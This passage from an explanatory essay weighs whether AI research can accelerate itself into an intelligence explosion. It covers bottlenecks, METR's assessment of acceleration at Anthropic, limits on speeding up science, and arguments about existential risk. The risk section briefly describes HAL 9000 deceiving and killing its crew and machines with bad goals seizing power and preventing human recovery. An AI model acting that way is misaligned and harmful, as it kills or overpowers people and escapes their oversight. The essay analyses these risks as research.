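Thorstad's second reason is that a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part. As with a job divided among copies, the part that AI can't speed up limits the whole, to tenfold if it is a tenth of the work:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people | If it is 1,000 times as fast |
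|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

This is a strong objection to inferring a thousandfold acceleration from a thousandfold increase in thinking speed. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year. Judging by the table, the pace could also jump late in the process. Once machines are very fast, raising their share of the work from 90% to 99% makes research overall about nine times as fast, whereas raising it from 50% to 90% makes it only about five times as fast.

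Experiments are the most likely bottleneck in AI research because they need chips as well as ideas. The growth equation omits them because it includes computation only for running AI researchers. If half the benefit of extra research effort depends on a matching increase in experiments, and the number of experiments is fixed, λ effectively falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With β at 0.4, the doubling time stops shrinking, and growth becomes exponential instead of singular.

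Defenders of the models can reply that more efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given ability takes half the computation, they can run twice as many experiments, and the original λ applies again. This reply holds if experiments on small models are a good guide to large ones, but not if researchers have to test each idea on a model as large as their best, because a full-size experiment always uses a large part of the available chips.

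Long training runs are a related bottleneck. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that each make the training of their successors slightly faster, so the time between generations keeps falling. Ord notes that if that time could keep falling indefinitely and quickly enough, it would satisfy his first condition, though Eth and Davidson don't suggest that it could. He expects training times to stop falling at some minimum. Eth and Davidson's argument therefore makes a rapid explosion more plausible but doesn't make a singular one possible.

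Thorstad's third reason is that growth in machines depends on physical resources. Transistors are already approaching the size of atoms and can't shrink much further, and every chip needs power and gives off heat. Solomonoff's loop therefore can't run forever. But Ord argues that if efficiency can rise by many orders of magnitude before it levels off, an equation that works for only a few years may still correctly describe most of the rise. In the example with β at 0.4, growth would reach a limit at a thousand times the starting level after 3.9 years. Software can also improve without smaller transistors, as the 700-fold gain in training efficiency between 2019 and 2026 shows.

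### Evidence from Anthropic

Most of the detailed public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, counts how much code the company's engineers produce. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, infers from this count how much more research each person gets done. METR itself then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and also looked at polls in which staff estimated their own productivity. The results are far apart because they measure different things:

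| Source | Quantity | Increase | Why it may be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day | 8 times | The code may be longer or less useful |
| Staff polls | Staff's guesses about their own productivity | About 12 times | People answered casually |
| Kwa | Research output per person | More than 2 times | It assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before |
| METR | Gain per year on an index of model capabilities | 1.9 times | The index covers tasks that are easy to check |

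#### Code and productivity

The amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. According to Anthropic, it began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

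Estimating how much more research eight times as much code would produce requires an assumption about how much code contributes. Suppose research depends equally on code and on everything else, so that multiplying either by four doubles the output. Eight times as much code then produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If code counts for only a third, research exactly doubles. Kwa finds that several standard economic models all imply more than a doubling, as long as the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that others at METR disagree.

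The assumption about quality is the weak point. If researchers spent half their time on work that code could not replace, even instant coding could only double their useful work. If the amount of code rose eightfold, much of the extra code would then be worth very little. One reader of Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong described something similar, saying that easier coding lets people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

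The staff polls are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't mean an equally faster company. For example, a programmer who finishes a tool in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run.

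#### METR's assessment

METR looked at results instead, mainly scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, including three models that the company had not released. Scores rose 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast after that date (95% interval). The unreleased models affected this estimate. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier one, without the newest of them, was about 1.7 times. METR also considered other evidence, and its overall estimate was a rough doubling, with a wider range.

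METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration now comes from the use of AI. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, AI would account for 8 of the extra 10. METR added that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

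Outsiders can't check most of this. METR got access by agreeing that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

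There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. It has also criticised Anthropic before, concluding in May that an Anthropic report had not adequately supported the claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had also not expected to find much acceleration. But team members disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, as did researchers at Anthropic.

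The figure applies to what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, so that a return to normal looks like an acceleration. On the other hand, METR's figure could be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AI may soon do more of the research alone. Like any claim about rates, "twice as fast" also depends on the scale used to measure progress.

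Anthropic had already set a threshold for this kind of acceleration in AI research, at two years of progress in one. By the time it crossed that threshold, it planned to have taken specific steps to protect its models from theft and monitor its own AI development. In August, it reported that its models had not reached the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seems to have crossed the threshold.

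#### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself. Anthropic was buying more chips throughout the period, and steady growth in computing power can keep progress going even if AI adds only a one-off boost. In the growth equation, the loop sustains itself only if progress would keep speeding up with the same chips and number of people.

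The estimates so far suggest that it would not. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch index made research about 9% more productive, but the loop needs 15%, so it would have to be between one and a half and two times as strong. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong.

These estimates can be reconciled, because the result depends heavily on how far one believes people's reports about their own productivity. Over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues studied, a loop at their threshold would have made research about nine times as productive, whereas the engineers reported a fourfold gain. If the true gain was only 40%, the same calculation makes the loop six to seven times too weak, which is within Naam's range.

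METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. That counts somewhat against Thorstad's second objection, at least in the short run. But METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and said it was not confident in its conclusion.

Ord suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR's assessment provides limited evidence of how long these times might be. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one of its three unreleased models in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. If each had helped to build the next, a generation would have taken only a month or two. But companies can train several models at once, so the gap between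 two finished models may be much shorter than the time one takes to contribute to another. METR also learned that AI was still speeding up research mainly by assisting people, so most rounds of the loop had to wait for a person to decide what to do next.

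## What speed, breadth and better use of data would change in practice

Suppose that machines become faster, more numerous and better at using data, but never gain a new quality of intelligence. Some of the consequences that people expect from an intelligence explosion could still follow:

| Claimed consequence | Would speed, breadth and better use of data be enough? | Would a new quality of intelligence help? |
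|---|---|---|
| Decades of research take a few years | Yes, where computers can check the results. Elsewhere it depends on the experiments. | Yes, if it led to fewer or better experiments |
| Machines outpace human institutions | Yes | It isn't needed |
| Machines have thoughts that no human could follow | Yes, if people only lack the time | It is needed if no amount of time would be enough |
| Machines predict or control nearly everything | No | Not much, because the main obstacles are missing data, chaos and physical limits |

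### A ten-year project

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that could replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expects a tenfold speed-up in biology and medicine, with 50 to 100 years of research taking 5 to 10 years. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites his estimate.

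Consider a project that takes ten years. The researchers spend two years thinking, which includes reading, planning and analysing results, and eight years on experiments that take a year each:

| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Thinking is 10 times as fast | 2.4 months | 8 years | 8.2 years |
| Thinking is 1,000 times as fast | 18 hours | 8 years | 8 years |
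| The same, and half the experiments turn out to be unnecessary | 18 hours | 4 years | 4 years |
| The same, and the remaining four run at the same time | 18 hours | 1 year | 1 year |

Faster thinking alone can save at most two years, and thinking ten times faster saves most of that. To reach Amodei's tenfold speed-up, the researchers also have to cut seven years from the experiments.

More thinking could help them do this, even if the thinking was no better than before. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast could put 83 years of thought into a month of planning. It might find that someone had already done one of the experiments, or that old data ruled out the idea behind another. Biologists now often look up a protein's shape in AlphaFold's predictions instead of spending months working it out in a laboratory. Running experiments at the same time is harder, because none of them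 can depend on the result of another.

A new quality of intelligence could matter most in choosing experiments. One respondent to an expert survey in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) described a project that spent 12 months of experiments trying to optimise the wrong thing. The respondent wasn't sure that a faster AI with the same intellect would have avoided the mistake. An automated laboratory that ran day and night might waste money faster than one run by people.

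### Fields with quick and slow tests

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI may speed up different fields at different rates, depending on how well each can remove delays in testing. In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean have removed much of the delay. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day. By contrast, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has 17 candidate molecules, all still in development. Software is closer to mathematics because a computer can run most tests in seconds or minutes.

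Drug trials are slow for reasons that have little to do with thinking. To find out whether a cancer drug helps more people survive for five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years. *Agentic Economies* suggests that AI could speed up recruitment by matching patients to trials, but doctors would still have to follow those patients for five years. Doctors can sometimes use an earlier sign instead, such as whether tumours shrink, if past trials show that it predicts survival.

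Chip factories take years to build, and an advanced chip then spends about three months in production. Machines might design a shorter process, but they would have to test it on real chips. Social change can be even slower. Voters have to accept a school reform before it can begin, and if it is meant to raise people's earnings as adults, nobody can measure its full effect until the pupils have grown up.

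Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much AI could increase scientific output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that if everyone used today's AI, output would roughly double in computing and statistics and rise by 41% in chemistry. If AI did all the non-physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some fields, such as computing and mathematics, but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work.

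These figures come from an economic model that doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment or the quality of hypotheses. They also describe how much research a fixed budget would produce, not how long a project would take. A laboratory that ran four projects at once instead of one would quadruple its output, but a patient might still wait eight years for a particular cure.

### What scientists report

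AI already seems to be moving the delays in science from thinking to testing. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

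Some of the saved time goes into checking the AI's work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it on such checks. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent users of AI. Seven hours is therefore a doubtful estimate for scientists in general. This possible bias matters less for the finding that the backlog is growing, since frequent users are the most likely to show what happens when ideas become easy to produce.

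More ideas don't necessarily lead to more discoveries. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and AI raises the number of ideas from 20 to 200. The laboratory will discover more only if someone can pick a better ten. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this as a selection problem that starts before any idea reaches the laboratory, because every simulation and model call costs money.

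Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two systems that do in hours the reading and analysis that would take a research team weeks or months. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist uses AI agents to debate and rank hypotheses, though human experts still chose which hypotheses to test. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, but showing that a treatment works takes much longer than finding a candidate.

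More output doesn't necessarily mean more breadth either. The scientists in the survey reported more insights from other fields, but also a tilt towards safer questions. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the tools may not explain all of the difference in output. But an AI with knowledge of every field won't broaden research much if people mainly use it on questions that already have plenty of data.

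### Keeping up with fast machines

Institutions can fall behind even when AI progresses at a human pace. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports a scenario from Chan and colleagues in which a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. If a year's worth took four weeks and that pace lasted six months, AI would make more than six years' worth of advances before most legislatures could pass a law.

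Governments could use fast machines too, for example to draft rules or inspect companies' code. But machines can't speed up elections, court hearings or public consultations nearly as much, because people need time to take part in them.

Speed can also produce thoughts that nobody can follow in practice. If a specialist needed a week to read each of OpenAI's 300 solutions, reading them all would take almost six years, even if each one was easy to understand. Hutter's outside observers, who watch a fast simulated society in slow motion, fall behind for the same reason. Someone supervising thousands of AI agents may be able to understand any one of their decisions but not have time to read them all. Other AI systems could write summaries, but the supervisor would then have to trust them.

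A thought that nobody could understand in any amount of time might require a new quality of intelligence. But a supervisor who has an hour to approve a plan can't easily tell whether a person would need a year to understand it or could never understand it.

Near-complete prediction is much less plausible, because chaos would limit even a perfect reasoner. Control can be easier than prediction. For example, a dam can keep a river's level fairly steady without anyone predicting next year's rain. But control takes physical work, such as building the dam, so controlling most of the world would take a great many machines, factories and cooperative people, however clever the controller was.

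### What follows for arguments about risk

#### Ordinary mistakes at great speed

Some people who think machines can only ever be better equipped than us still consider them dangerous, because they expect ordinary mistakes made very quickly and on a huge scale. One of their examples is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to make a space mission succeed and to hide its purpose from the crew. HAL resolves the conflict by killing the crew. It doesn't need a superior kind of mind to do this, because it controls their life support. In a real case from 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software that had no intelligence.

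A mistake that is rare for one person can happen every day when many AI copies are making decisions. Suppose one in a million decisions is disastrous. A person who makes 100 decisions a day would make a disastrous one about every 27 years, but a million AI copies working at the same rate would make about 100 a day. Because copies can share faults, many might also go wrong at once.

On this view, the problem is one for engineers, who can test machines for familiar faults, monitor them and restrict what they may do without approval. These precautions are sensible, but familiar mistakes aren't necessarily manageable if they do their damage before anyone notices. The view also leaves out deliberate harm, by machines with bad goals or by people who own many machines.

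#### Thorstad on existential risk

An existential catastrophe wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Thorstad points out that the best-known argument that AI could cause one, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, starts with an intelligence explosion. In that scenario, one project gets so far ahead that its machine can impose its will on everyone else. Bostrom and Yudkowsky then argue that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gain power and resources.

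Thorstad says that if there is no explosion, people who argue for existential risk have more to prove. A slower rise gives rivals time to compete and everyone else time to react. Less powerful machines might be able to hack computers, make money and influence people, but showing that this could destroy humanity takes further argument. He notes that even an attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. And if the danger is distant, safety work on today's systems may be irrelevant to later ones.

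He is right that these arguments need more support if there is no intelligence explosion, and he doesn't claim that they all fail. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than it seems, because survivors of a nuclear war could start to rebuild, while machines that stayed in power could prevent recovery. His point about distance has also weakened since he published the paper in 2024. Chan and colleagues report that some experts think AI research could be fully automated within the next few years.

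#### A decisive advantage without a difference in kind

Thorstad questions whether machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but a large enough advantage in speed and numbers might be just as decisive. If one of two equally good chess players has an hour per move and the other has a second, the first will win nearly every game. Chan and colleagues note that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that copying AI systems that can do this research could add the equivalent of millions.

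The Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports researchers' concern that a small lead could give one company or state a decisive advantage. If a year's worth of advances took four weeks, a rival three months behind would lack advances that would have taken more than three years at the old pace. Chan and colleagues add that even the prospect of such an advantage could lead to international conflict.

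This reply to Thorstad is strongest where machines can act through computers alone, as in hacking or finance. Someone who needed new weapons would have to build and test them, which would give others time to notice and respond. The delays that slow science could therefore provide some protection, though more against some dangers than others. Machines might find ways to attack hospitals' computers within days, while a new medicine they designed would still need years of trials.

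CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance, because people with different assumptions can interpret the same data differently. According to InfoCom, Chan and colleagues want inspectors inside AI companies, mandatory reports on how much research is automated, and the power to stop high-stakes experiments. These measures could be useful whether or not machines gain a new quality of intelligence. Chan and colleagues' proposal to limit how fast capabilities grow would also require agreement on a scale for measuring that growth.
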